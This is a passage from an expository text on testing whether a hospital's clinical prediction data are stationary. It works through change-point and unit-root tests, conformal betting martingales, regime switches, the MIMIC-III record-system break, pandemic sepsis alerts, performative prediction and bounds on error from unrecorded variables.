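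This test can also miss changes that cancel out. If the rate went from 4% to 6% midway through the first half, and from 6% back to 4% midway through the second, both halves average 5%. The hospital could compare the rates before and after each of the 59 boundaries between months and report the largest difference, but the largest of 59 differences will often look significant by chance. It can correct for this by shuffling the order of the admissions a thousand times, recording the largest difference each time, and checking how many of the shuffled differences exceed the real one. This works because every order is equally likely if the admissions are exchangeable.

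Comparing overall rates does not test whether the inputs or P(Y|X) changed. To test for both, the hospital can train a second model to predict whether an admission came from the early or the late half, using both the inputs and the outcome. If the halves have the same distribution, the second model will be right about half the time. On 10,000 cases split evenly between the halves and not used in training, an accuracy above 50.8% would be significant at the 5% level. The test cannot detect differences that the second model failed to learn. The second model may also succeed because of a harmless change, such as a new format for ward numbers, so a significant result does not show that the first model's predictions got worse.

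Dependent cases cause false alarms in this test, just as they made the error margin too narrow in the first section. If infections spread so that patients come in groups of ten with the same outcome, the correct threshold for the difference is 0.85 points instead of 0.27. A hospital that used 0.27 would often find changes that never happened.

### Unit-root tests and their opposites

Economists, who usually work with short and strongly dependent series, developed tests for a more specific kind of change. Let yₜ be the deterioration rate in month t, measured from its long-run average, and suppose that

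yₜ = φ × yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where eₜ is a random shock. If φ is between −1 and 1, the effect of each shock fades and the rate keeps returning to its average. If φ = 1, the series has a *unit root*. Shocks then last for ever, and the rate wanders without returning to any particular level.

The Dickey–Fuller test and its augmented version (ADF) take a unit root as the null hypothesis, while the KPSS test, which Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin published in 1992, takes stationarity. Weak evidence isn't enough to reject the null hypothesis, so a hospital that uses ADF has to find evidence that its rate is stable. With KPSS, it can keep assuming stability until the evidence against it is strong.

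Sixty monthly rates are weak evidence about whether the rate is stationary. Suppose φ is 0.95, so that half of a shock's effect is gone after about 14 months. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.04, which puts 0.95 only a little over one standard error below 1. The ADF test rejects a unit root only when the estimate is nearly three standard errors below 1, so the hospital would usually fail to reject it even though the rate is stationary.

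Measuring more often may not help. Kom Samo and Roberts simulated a stationary process at about 10,000 points, spaced 0.001 apart on an interval of length 10, and applied ADF and two related tests. The p-values were 0.24, 0.28 and 0.46, so none of the three tests detected stationarity. The process stayed strongly correlated over distances of about 1, so the path contained perhaps ten nearly independent stretches, and a finer grid would not have added any.

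Kom Samo and Roberts's simulation supports the claim that a test with non-stationarity as its null hypothesis, such as ADF, can never establish non-stationarity. They conclude more broadly that a finite record can hardly ever show that a process is non-stationary, but KPSS can reject stationarity when the evidence is strong enough. A cautious hospital would run both tests. If ADF rejects its null hypothesis and KPSS does not, the rate probably returns to a stable average, while the opposite result suggests that it does not. If neither test rejects, the record has too little information to decide.

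Both kinds of test can miss many changes in the distribution. Shen and Wirjanto note that the unit root is defined only for linear autoregressive models, like the equation above, with shocks of finite variance. A series whose shocks suddenly double in size has no unit root, but it is not stationary either. A monthly rate also leaves out most of the information the model uses. If younger patients become more likely to deteriorate and older ones less likely, the rate can stay at 5% while P(Y|X) changes for everyone.

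### A general test of the i.i.d. assumption

*A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (Li, Mueller and Yao, 2025) proposes a test that does not require a specific alternative, such as a jump or a unit root. It works on images and networks as well as numbers. The null hypothesis is that all n cases are i.i.d. If that is true, admissions a day apart should be no more alike, on average, than admissions four years apart.

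The user chooses a function h(x, y), called a kernel, that scores each pair of cases, for example by how close together they are. For each t between 0 and 1, the test adds up the scores of all pairs at most nt places apart in the record and divides by the number of all pairs:

U(t) = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ h(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), over pairs with 0 < |i − j| ≤ nt

If the cases are i.i.d., U(t) should be close to u(t) × U(1), where u(t) is the share of all pairs that lie within that distance. The test statistic is √n times the largest gap between U(t) and u(t) × U(1). The test estimates how large a gap chance would produce by multiplying each case's estimated contribution by a random number, recomputing the gap, and repeating this many times.

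Li and colleagues compared their general test with five others on simulated data, using samples of 400 and 800. On i.i.d. data, it rejected 5.6% of the smaller samples and 5.0% of the larger ones, against an intended 5%. The specialised tests could do better on the violations they were designed for, but each failed on some of the others. For example, a test for changes in the mean failed to detect a change in variance, and tests for correlation over time had little power to detect it. The general test had some power against every violation, and it was sometimes the best when the data were correlated and their distribution also changed.

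One of the comparisons was unfair. A method based on reconstruction error, which practitioners use to detect drift, failed in every scenario, but Li and colleagues had used the odd-numbered cases as the reference and the even-numbered ones as the new data. Both sets covered the whole period, so a gradual drift or a change halfway through affected them equally. The method would have been more likely to succeed with early cases as the reference and late ones as the new data.

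Ryabko's point about alternatives also applies to the new test, because the kernel determines what it can detect. The guarantee of high power against a single change requires the average score of an early pair or a late pair to differ from that of a mixed pair. If the kernel compares only ages, a change in blood pressure will go unnoticed. This choice also affected the results on real data. The test rejected the i.i.d. hypothesis for the first 800 images in a well-known set of handwritten digits, with a p-value of 0.000. When Li and colleagues reduced each image to a short summary, the p-value was 0.569. They describe the summaries as "justified as IID", but the test only failed to find a violation in them.

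A rejection is also hard to interpret, because dependence between cases can cause one even if the distribution stayed the same. The test rejected for hourly air-pollution readings from Beijing, but one hour's pollution resembles the next hour's, so the result does not show that the distribution changed. At the hospital, an infection that spreads through a ward could cause a rejection in the same way. The test may also require too much computation, since 100,000 admissions form about 5 billion pairs, and the largest sample in the published experiments had 800 cases.

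### Betting against exchangeability

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, test exchangeability, a weaker assumption than i.i.d., by betting against it as cases arrive. The method works with any prediction model. The hospital can apply it to old records in order, or to new admissions as they come in.

The first step is to give each case a score, which can be any number computed from the case with a rule fixed on separate data. Suppose the hospital uses the result of a particular blood test. It then ranks each case among all cases so far, including the case itself. The conformal p-value of case n is

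pₙ = (number of lower scores + θₙ × number of equal scores) / n

where θₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the cases are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to have any rank, and the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The distribution of blood results doesn't matter.

The hospital can now bet against uniformity. It starts with capital of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever a p-value is below 0.5, and multiplies it by 0.5 otherwise. If the first five p-values are 0.31, 0.72, 0.08, 0.44 and 0.19, the capital goes to 1.5, 0.75, 1.13, 1.69 and 2.53. Under exchangeability, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so the expected capital stays constant and the process is a martingale. Vovk and colleagues call it a conformal test martingale because it uses conformal p-values.

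Ville's inequality turns capital into evidence. For any c above 1, if the cases are exchangeable,

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If a gambler who planned to stop at 100 got there more than 1% of the time, their average capital would exceed the 1 they started with, which is impossible with fair bets. A hospital that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many cases it examines.

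Now suppose the laboratory replaces its analyser with one that gives lower readings, so that 80% of new results fall below the old median. To keep the ranking stable, the hospital ranks 10,000 admissions before it places its first bet. After the change, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.8 × ln 1.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.186

per case. Reaching 100 requires a total growth of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so about 25 cases are enough if the analyser changes just as the betting starts.

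Detection takes much longer if the change comes later. Before the change, half of the p-values fall on each side of 0.5, so the logarithm of the capital changes by an average of 0.5 × ln 1.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.144 per case. A win followed by a loss, for example, leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the capital. The average capital stays at 1 because a few very lucky sequences offset the typical decline. After 100 unchanged cases, the capital has typically fallen to less than a millionth. The hospital then needs about 100 cases after the change to reach the threshold, most of them to recover its losses. After 50,000 unchanged cases, it would need almost 39,000.

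It might never get there, because the new cases enter the ranking too. Once the ranking contains as many new results as old ones, only about 62% of new p-values fall below 0.5, assuming the new results are evenly spread on each side of the old median. This bet needs 63% to break even. In some of Vovk and colleagues' experiments, the capital stopped growing once the new distribution had become the usual one. A bet on low p-values also loses money if the new analyser reads higher. Vovk and colleagues therefore use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which divides its capital between a bet on low p-values, a bet on high ones and no bet, and moves a little money between the three after every case.

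The score a test uses determines which changes it cannot detect. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, ran them on 1,000 more white wines, and then switched to red. They counted how many red wines it took for the test's capital to reach 100, the threshold for an alarm, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

| Score | Median number of red wines before the alarm |
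|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 |
| Signed error of a neural network | 55 |
| Signed error of a random forest | 70 |
| Absolute error of a random forest | 222 |
| Absolute error of a support vector model | 720 |

With the last score, at least a quarter of the runs never raised an alarm. The first score was the fastest, but it ignores the quality ratings, so it would raise the same alarm for a covariate shift that didn't make the predictions worse. It would also miss a concept shift that didn't change the inputs. Scores based on errors detect a change more slowly but are closer to what a user cares about. The neural network's accuracy fell the most after the switch to red wine, and its martingale also grew the fastest of those based on errors.

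With any of these scores, a flexible bet may make money from the yearly cycle even if the distribution is the same every year. Scoring each case by its difference from the usual value for that month removes most of this effect.

### Restarting the bet

Two older procedures avoid having to recover lost capital. CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, divides the present capital by the lowest value it has had so far. This is the capital of someone who started with 1 at the best possible moment, chosen with hindsight. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a new gambler starts with a capital of 1 before every case, and the hospital adds up what all of them hold. Writing Sₙ for the original capital after n cases,

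CUSUM: the largest Sₙ/Sᵢ over i = 0, …, n − 1

Shiryaev–Roberts: the sum of Sₙ/Sᵢ over i = 0, …, n − 1

Under either procedure, someone in effect starts with a full unit of capital when the analyser changes, so losses from earlier years no longer matter.

Starting so many fresh bets weakens the guarantee. One of them will eventually grow large by chance, so a false alarm is no longer rare over an unlimited time. With a threshold of c, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases, so a threshold of 100 would be far too low for 100,000 admissions. Under exchangeability each gambler holds 1 on average, so the Shiryaev–Roberts sum averages N after N cases, and the chance that it reaches c within N cases is at most N/c. To keep that chance at or below 1% over the whole record, the hospital needs a threshold of 10 million. At the growth rate above, a fresh bet reaches that threshold about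 87 cases after the change, while the original bet would need 39,000 if 50,000 unchanged cases came first.

The advantage was much smaller in the wine experiment. With the random forest's signed errors, the original bet took 70 red wines to reach a threshold of 100, CUSUM took 68 to reach 10,000, and Shiryaev–Roberts took 64 to reach a million. The first two figures suggest that the original capital had fallen only to about a hundredth of its starting value over the 1,000 white wines, whereas the fixed bet of 1.5 and 0.5 would typically have fallen to about 10⁻⁶². A gentler strategy reduces the need to restart, but it still loses capital while the distribution stays the same.

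### When a test finds nothing

How much a passed test shows depends on how likely the test was to detect the change in question. Suppose the hospital began giving early antibiotics halfway through the five years, and this cut the risk of deterioration from 30% to 15% for the 1% of patients with a particular blood result. The overall deterioration rate would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, which a comparison of the two halves would detect about one time in five. A comparison restricted to those patients would almost certainly detect the change, since about 150 of 500 deteriorated in the first half and 75 of 500 in the second. But the hospital would have to know to test that group. If it instead tested 200 groups at the 5% level, it should expect about ten false alarms even if nothing had changed.

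The chance of detecting a change depends as much on when it happened as on its size. Suppose the overall rate rose from 5% to 6% in the final month, which had about 1,700 admissions. This would raise the second half's average by only 0.03 percentage points, so the test comparing the halves would detect the rise barely more often than it raises a false alarm. Comparing the final month with all earlier months would still miss the rise about half the time. A change in the final month matters most because next month's patients will probably resemble that month's.

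If all of these tests pass, the hospital can conclude that its records probably contain no change of a kind and size that the tests could reliably detect. That supports treating the five years as a single training set. The conclusion applies only to those five years, because the records can't show a change that begins after the last admission.

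## Allowing for changes the sample does not contain

Suppose the hospital's 60 months of records pass every test in the previous section and show no break, meaning no change from one regime to another. Even on generous assumptions, this is only weak evidence that breaks are rare and that next year will have none.

### The chance of a break next year

Assume that a break occurs in any month with the same probability λ, whatever happened in the other months. The chance of 60 quiet months in a row is then (1 − λ)⁶⁰. This is 55% if λ is 1% and only 0.2% if λ is 10%, so the hospital can rule out a rate of 10% but not one of 1%. The highest rate that it cannot rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

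(1 − λ)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which gives λ = 4.9% a month. At that rate, the chance of at least one break in the next 12 months is 45%.

That figure is an upper limit. For a best estimate, the hospital needs a prior distribution for λ. With Laplace's uniform prior, the chance that n quiet months are followed by m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Here that is 61/73, or 84%, which leaves a 16% chance of a break. The chance of a break is 9% under Jeffreys's prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and 14% under a uniform prior on the yearly rate instead of the monthly one. A record with no breaks gives little evidence about which prior is right.

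More patients would not lower the limit, because it depends only on the number of months observed. A hospital ten times as large would have a million admissions and the same 45% limit. A hospital would need 58 years without a break to bring the limit down to 5%, and no hospital has used the same drugs and record system for that long.

The limit also assumes that the tests would have detected any break. If they detect only half of all breaks, the highest rate compatible with detecting none doubles to 9.7% a month, and the limit on the probability of a break next year rises to 71%.

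All of these figures assume that λ never changes. The hospital has replaced the assumption that its patients' distribution is stationary with the assumption that the rate of breaks is, which is Hume's regress again. The new assumption is doubtful because many breaks have scheduled causes. If the hospital has signed a contract for a new record system that starts in March, a break next year is nearly certain, however few breaks there were in the past five years. Breaks will also tend to be less frequent in the middle of a long contract than in the year it ends.

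Records from other hospitals can supply examples of breaks that this hospital's records lack. If 20 similar hospitals had 30 breaks in total over five years, the rate is 0.3 per hospital per year, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 26%. The estimate depends on the hospitals being alike, which staff can at least investigate. It is least reliable for causes that affect every hospital at once. For example, records from 20 hospitals for 2015 to 2019 include no pandemic, even though they cover 100 hospital-years.

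### A regime that outlasts the sample

A *hidden Markov chain* describes what comes after a break, which a break rate does not. It has an unrecorded state that changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Each day's observation depends only on that day's state. The calm or busy ward in the previous section fits this model if nobody records its state.

Suppose the hospital has two regimes. In regime A, 4% of patients deteriorate, and in regime B, 8% do. The regime stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.999, so each regime lasts 1,000 days on average. Like the ward, this process is stationary if each regime has probability 1/2 on the first day.

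A sample of 500 days has 499 opportunities for a switch, and the probability of no switch is 0.999⁴⁹⁹, or about 61%. Most such samples therefore come from a single regime. At 55 admissions a day, a sample has about 27,000 cases. If they all come from regime A, the hospital will measure a rate close to 4%, and Hoeffding's inequality will give a margin of 0.8 percentage points. The interval excludes both the 8% rate of regime B and the long-run average of 6%. It is valid for regime A but not for the whole process, because patients admitted weeks apart nearly always share a regime and so are not independent. The hospital gets about one independent observation of the regime per 1,000 days of records.

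The hospital also cannot work out from a quiet sample how long its regime will last. After 500 days without a switch, the 95% confidence interval for daily persistence runs from 0.994 to 1. At 0.994, regimes last under six months on average, and at 1 the current regime never ends.

Someone who knew the true persistence could calculate how quickly the sample goes out of date. If regime A applied on the last day of the sample, it applies h days later with probability ½ + ½ × 0.998ʰ.

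| Days after the sample | Chance that regime A applies | Expected deterioration rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 97% | 4.1% |
| 365 | 74% | 5.0% |
| 1,825 | 51% | 5.9% |

If the hospital treats the distribution as fixed, its expected rate would be nearly right for next month but a third too low over five years. So whether the assumption is justified depends partly on how long the hospital means to use the model before checking it again.

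### Stationary with respect to what

When regime B replaces regime A, the hospital's P(Y|X) changes. If a colleague had recorded the regime all along as a variable H, then in the colleague's data P(Y|X, H) would stay the same and only the value of H would change. Both descriptions fit the same events. The same applies to the early-antibiotics policy if H is the policy in force.

Whether a process counts as stationary therefore depends on the variables people record and the length of time they consider. Without H, 500 days of this hospital's records will usually look i.i.d. Five years will contain about two breaks on average. Over five hundred years, the process would keep returning to the same two regimes, with a long-run rate of about 6%.

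This redescription is always possible, since H can be defined as "whichever distribution applies today", so it explains nothing by itself. It becomes useful when someone can record H, or when its values recur. A hospital that had experienced both regimes and knew their rates could recognise a switch from A to B after about eight days of outcomes, but one that had seen only regime A would not know to look for a rate of 8%. Many changes also never reverse. A hospital that replaces its record system won't go back to the old one, so there is no long run over which the two systems average out.

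### The 2008 break in MIMIC-III

One medical database contains a break of this kind. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2016) describes records of 38,597 adults who received intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. During that period, the intensive care units switched their record system from CareVue to MetaVision. To protect privacy, the database shifts each patient's dates by a different random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200, so users cannot put patients in order of admission or compare early ones with late ones.

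Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained permission to see the true years. They took 21,877 first stays in intensive care and used the first 24 hours of each to predict whether the patient would die there. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. When the hospital changed systems in 2008, the models' discrimination fell sharply. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUROC up to 0.29 lower than in its first test year.

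The new system used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on the old codes therefore received empty heart rate columns and could not use the columns that held the new readings. The people buying the new system could have predicted this problem, but no statistical test could have predicted it from the 2001 to 2007 records.

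Nestor and colleagues then had clinical experts sort the 181 coded measurements into 68 groups, with both heart-rate codes in one group. The random forest's largest fall shrank to 0.06. Both experiments used the same patients and dates, so how much the distribution changed in 2008 depended on how the patients were described. Grouping helped less with one type of neural network, whose largest fall went from 0.22 to 0.13. The experts could also see both sets of codes when they made the groups. A hospital in 2007 could not have listed codes that did not exist yet, though it could have planned to match the new codes to the old ones on the day of the change.

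The shuffled dates hid most of this problem, because users of the public database had to mix all the years together and split the patients at random. When Nestor and colleagues did the same, the random forest with the raw codes scored an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 over the separate test years.

A record can also appear unbroken because someone removed the break. MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, leaves out the data from the old system, as Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) note in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*. Using its years without a change of system to calculate λ would mean counting years that the curators had selected for having only one system.

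### Sepsis alerts in 2020

The next break, the arrival of COVID-19, came on a date nobody chose. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and during the first wave of the pandemic. The model raised an alert for 9% of patients each day three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case, and for 21% three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

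The numbers don't clearly show that the model broke down, although people often cite this case as an example of that. The share of patients with alerts more than doubled, but the number of alerts rose by only 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day across the 24 hospitals. The rest of the increase in the share came from a drop in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker. If all the missing patients had been ones without alerts, the share would have risen to 14% even if the model had kept raising exactly the same alerts.

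The remaining increase might be a covariate shift, in which more patients had readings that indicated danger, or a concept shift, in which the same readings no longer indicated the same risk. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, take the second view, describing the Michigan alerts as spurious and writing that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, since a virus was now causing many of the fevers. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, so their counts can't confirm it. They add that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital without the staff to answer them.

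The pandemic did not affect every model in this way. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined six models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, and found neither a surge in alerts nor a significant change in AUROC between years. Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium, but the researchers judged that this made no difference to the models' clinical usefulness. (Some of them work for a company that develops such models.) Even a hospital that had foreseen the pandemic could not have inferred from that alone what would happen to its own model.

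### Changes that the model causes

The hospital can be certain of one change that its sample does not contain. Starting next month, every doctor will see the model's score, which no doctor saw during the past five years.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a general argument about this kind of change, now known as the Lucas critique. Governments were using statistical relations from past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that those relations depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently once the policy changes. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and half a point lower for each point of unexpected inflation. While everyone expects 2%, higher inflation goes with lower unemployment in the data, and a government might conclude that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. If it raises inflation to 6% and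 keeps it there, people come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5%.

Something similar could happen with the 3 a.m. blood tests, which indicate high risk because doctors order them only when worried. If the hospital starts giving monitored beds to patients with high scores, a doctor who wants one for a patient has a reason to order a night test. The tests would then become more common and a less reliable sign of danger.

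Scores can also change outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a case in which doctors treat a patient because of a high predicted risk, the treatment works, and the model then appears to have overestimated the risk. The opposite effect is also possible at the hospital, because its definition of deterioration includes going to intensive care. A doctor may respond to a high score by transferring a patient who would otherwise have stayed on the ward, and the transfer makes the prediction come true.

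These effects can cancel out. Suppose that 17 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 17% would have deteriorated if nobody had seen the scores. Early treatment prevents deterioration in six of them, and doctors send six of the other 83 to intensive care as a precaution. The observed rate is still 17%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, although the scores changed the outcome for 12 patients.

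### Retraining on the model's own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this feedback a mathematical form. They call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In place of a single distribution there is a *distribution map*, which assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) that results from using it. The usual response to a change in the data is to retrain, which means choosing the next model to minimise the expected loss on the data that the last one produced:

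θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss over D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data gives the same model back.

Suppose the hospital has a second model, which predicts how many hours of nursing a patient will receive. Managers schedule nurses according to the predictions, and nurses spend the hours they have, so that

mean hours = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

Before there is a model, patients receive 10 hours, so the first model predicts 10. Once managers use it, patients receive 15 hours, and the second model predicts 15. The third predicts 17.5. Each round halves the distance to 20, which is the stable prediction because predicting 20 leads to 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 hours. Retraining can behave quite differently with a factor other than 0.5.

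| Factor | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Converges to 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Converges to 6.67 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Rises by 10 each time |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Rises faster and faster |

In the last row the only stable prediction is −50 hours, and retraining moves away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let ε be the most the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and β measures how much the slope of the loss changes with the data or the model. For squared error in the nursing example, γ/β is 1 and ε is the size of the factor, so retraining converges if the factor lies between −1 and 1. They also show that retraining can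 fail to converge if any one of the conditions on ε, γ and β does not hold.

A stable model doesn't always have the lowest error. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a coin will come up heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability, 0.5 + μ + εθ, depends on that prediction. When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75%, and the true probability is also 75%. A model that predicts 83% raises the true probability to only about 77%, but its squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A hospital that judged its models only by their error after release could end up rewarding one that pushes outcomes towards its own predictions.

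### Thresholds

The convergence theorem requires small changes in the model to have small effects, and hospitals often break that condition by acting on a threshold. Suppose patients have a 30% risk of deteriorating without early treatment and a 15% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more. A model trained on untreated patients predicts 30%, so doctors treat them all and 15% deteriorate. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 15%, so doctors treat none of them and 30% deteriorate. Further retraining keeps alternating between the two figures. No single prediction is right, because any prediction of 20% or more leads to a rate of 15%, and any lower prediction leads to a rate of 30%.

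In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) therefore call the assumption of weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice". They remove it by letting the hospital choose at random among several models. In the threshold example, the hospital could predict 20% for two thirds of these patients and just under 20% for the others. Doctors would treat the first group, and the overall rate would be ⅔ × 15% + ⅓ × 30% = 20%. No single prediction would fit the combined data noticeably better, so the hospital would have no reason to retrain.

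It would still be a bad policy, because a third of the patients would go without a treatment that halves their risk. Treating everyone would bring the deterioration rate down to 15%. Stable predictions fit the data they produce, but this hospital cares more about how many patients deteriorate. It could avoid the problem by training the model to predict the risk *without* treatment, but then it would need to keep learning about untreated patients.

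Finding a stable mixture also takes many releases. With Farina and Perdomo's method, the number grows roughly as d × ln(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the acceptable excess loss. For ten parameters and an ε of 0.01, that is about 46 releases, ignoring constants and smaller factors, or almost four years at one release a month. The distribution map has to stay the same throughout, so that a given model would always produce the same data. This is again a stationarity assumption, now about how people respond to the model, and it would fail if doctors gradually learned to trust the alerts or to ignore them.

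### Strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong feedback using the same linear form as the nursing example. He calls the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model a *stable signal*, which here is the 10 hours that patients would receive anyway. He adds a penalty δ for large predictions, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges whenever the size of the factor is below 1 + δ. With a factor of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.5, the predictions settle at 33.3 hours instead of growing without limit.

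But at that point patients receive 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50 hours, so the stable prediction is a third too low. The penalty controls the feedback but makes the predictions miscalibrated. Hardt proves that retraining recovers the *direction* of the stable signal. If the factor is the same for everyone, a patient who would need twice as much nursing without the model also gets twice the prediction. That is enough to rank patients, but not to decide how many nurses to hire.

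Hardt also shows how to measure the factor from three successive models. In the first row of the table, the predictions rose by 5 hours and then by 2.5, so the factor is 2.5/5, or 0.5. The hospital can then calculate the stable prediction of 20 hours without more retraining. Hardt points out that this shortcut fails if something else changes in the meantime. If patients become slightly sicker after the second model and the baseline rises from 10 hours to 11, the third prediction is 18.5 hours instead of 17.5. The hospital would then estimate a factor of 0.7 and a stable prediction of 26.7 hours, but the correct values are 0.5 and 22 hours.

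### Measuring the feedback

Hardt thinks a model's influence in real settings is too large to treat as a small correction, and Farina and Perdomo cite empirical cases from medicine, education and online search. But their own contributions are theorems, and theorems can't determine the factor for a particular hospital. The old records can't either, because they were made before any doctor had seen a score.

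*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes detecting such feedback by *intervention testing*. Its example is a lender whose decision to grant a loan may itself keep the applicant solvent. The most direct intervention at the hospital would be to calculate every patient's score but show doctors the scores of only a randomly chosen half. Any difference in outcomes between the halves that is larger than chance would produce is then an effect of showing the score.

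How long this takes depends on the size of the effect. If showing the score cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, about 120 patients in each group give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it cuts the risk from 17% to 15%, each group needs about 5,300 patients for the same chance. The hospital has 20,000 admissions a year, a fifth of them with high scores, so it would have to hide half of its high scores for more than two and a half years to reach that number.

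## Checking for variables that were not recorded

A hidden variable, like frailty in the earlier example, can change patients' risk without changing their records. Let X be 1 for patients with a particular set of readings, and let U be 1 for patients who carry a resistant strain of bacteria that the hospital's laboratory does not test for. Patients with X = 1 deteriorate with probability 0.2 if U = 0 and 0.8 if U = 1. Carriers are as common among these patients as among other patients, so U is independent of X.

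During the five years, 10% of patients carry the strain, so the model learns that the risk for X = 1 is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

In the sixth year the share of carriers grows to 60%, and the risk becomes

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56

The inputs look exactly as before, and the model still predicts 0.26.

The error of 0.30 is the difference in risk between patients with and without the strain (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6) multiplied by the change in the share of carriers (0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5). A hidden variable causes little error if either number is small. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for the error from applying a trial's treatment effect to a different population.

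### Bounds on the risk

Even if the hospital has no idea how common the strain will be, the risk for X = 1 must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If the hospital has reason to believe that at most 30% of patients will carry the strain, it can lower the upper bound to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

These bounds depend on the figures 0.2 and 0.8, which the hospital can't get from records that omit U. The average would also be 0.26 if 26% of patients had a risk of 1 and the rest had a risk of 0, and the bounds would then be 0 and 1. But the hospital may be able to measure U for some past patients. Suppose the laboratory tests stored blood from 500 patients with X = 1 and finds that 50 are carriers. If 40 of the carriers and 90 of the other 450 patients deteriorated, the estimated risks are 0.8 and 0.2. The 95% margins are about 11 percentage points for carriers and 4 for the others, so cautious bounds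 would be 0.16 and 0.91.

That only works for a variable that someone has thought of. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound that doesn't require anyone to name the variable. They study language models, where information may be hidden because it is not in the text, such as facts about the writer, or because the model's numerical representation of the text loses it. The hospital has the same problem if a nurse typed "very unsteady" into the notes and the model reads only the numerical columns. Their bound, adapted from earlier work on causal effects, is

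|error| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Here σ is the typical size of the variation that the recorded variables don't explain, and ν measures how much the distribution of the recorded variables changes, where 1 means no change. C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation that the hidden variables would explain. C_D measures how much larger the shift is when the hidden variables are included. ρ is at most 1 and measures how far the hidden variables that shift are also the ones that would explain the remaining variation.

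Lin and colleagues use the formula to bound a model's average loss, but it also applies to an average outcome. For the resistant strain, σ is √(0.26 × 0.74) ≈ 0.44, ν is 1, C_Y is 0.41, C_D is 1.67 and ρ is 1. The bound is their product, 0.30, which is exactly the model's error.

The hospital can't calculate C_Y, C_D or ρ without U, but Lin and colleagues suggest benchmarking them against recorded variables. The hospital could pretend that it never recorded age, and calculate C_Y and C_D for age by comparing two past years. If these were 0.2 and 0.5, a hidden variable as strong as age would move the risk by at most 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.44 ≈ 0.04, and the hospital could report a range of 0.22 to 0.30. The true risk of 0.56 is far outside that range, because the strain explains more than age does and spread much faster than the hospital's age mix changed. Benchmarking relies on hidden variables behaving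 like recorded ones, which is least likely in an outbreak.

### Variation between months

The share of carriers may also have varied during the five years, and some kinds of variation leave a trace in the outcomes. Checking for it takes a lot of patients, so suppose the hospital pools its records with its neighbours' and has 400 patients with X = 1 each month, of whom 26% deteriorate on average. If each patient has the same risk and they are independent, the monthly rate has a standard deviation of

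√(0.26 × 0.74 / 400) ≈ 0.022

Suppose the observed rates have a standard deviation of 0.05. Statisticians call this excess *overdispersion*. Variances add, so some factor that patients in the same month share must contribute a standard deviation of about

√(0.05² − 0.022²) ≈ 0.045

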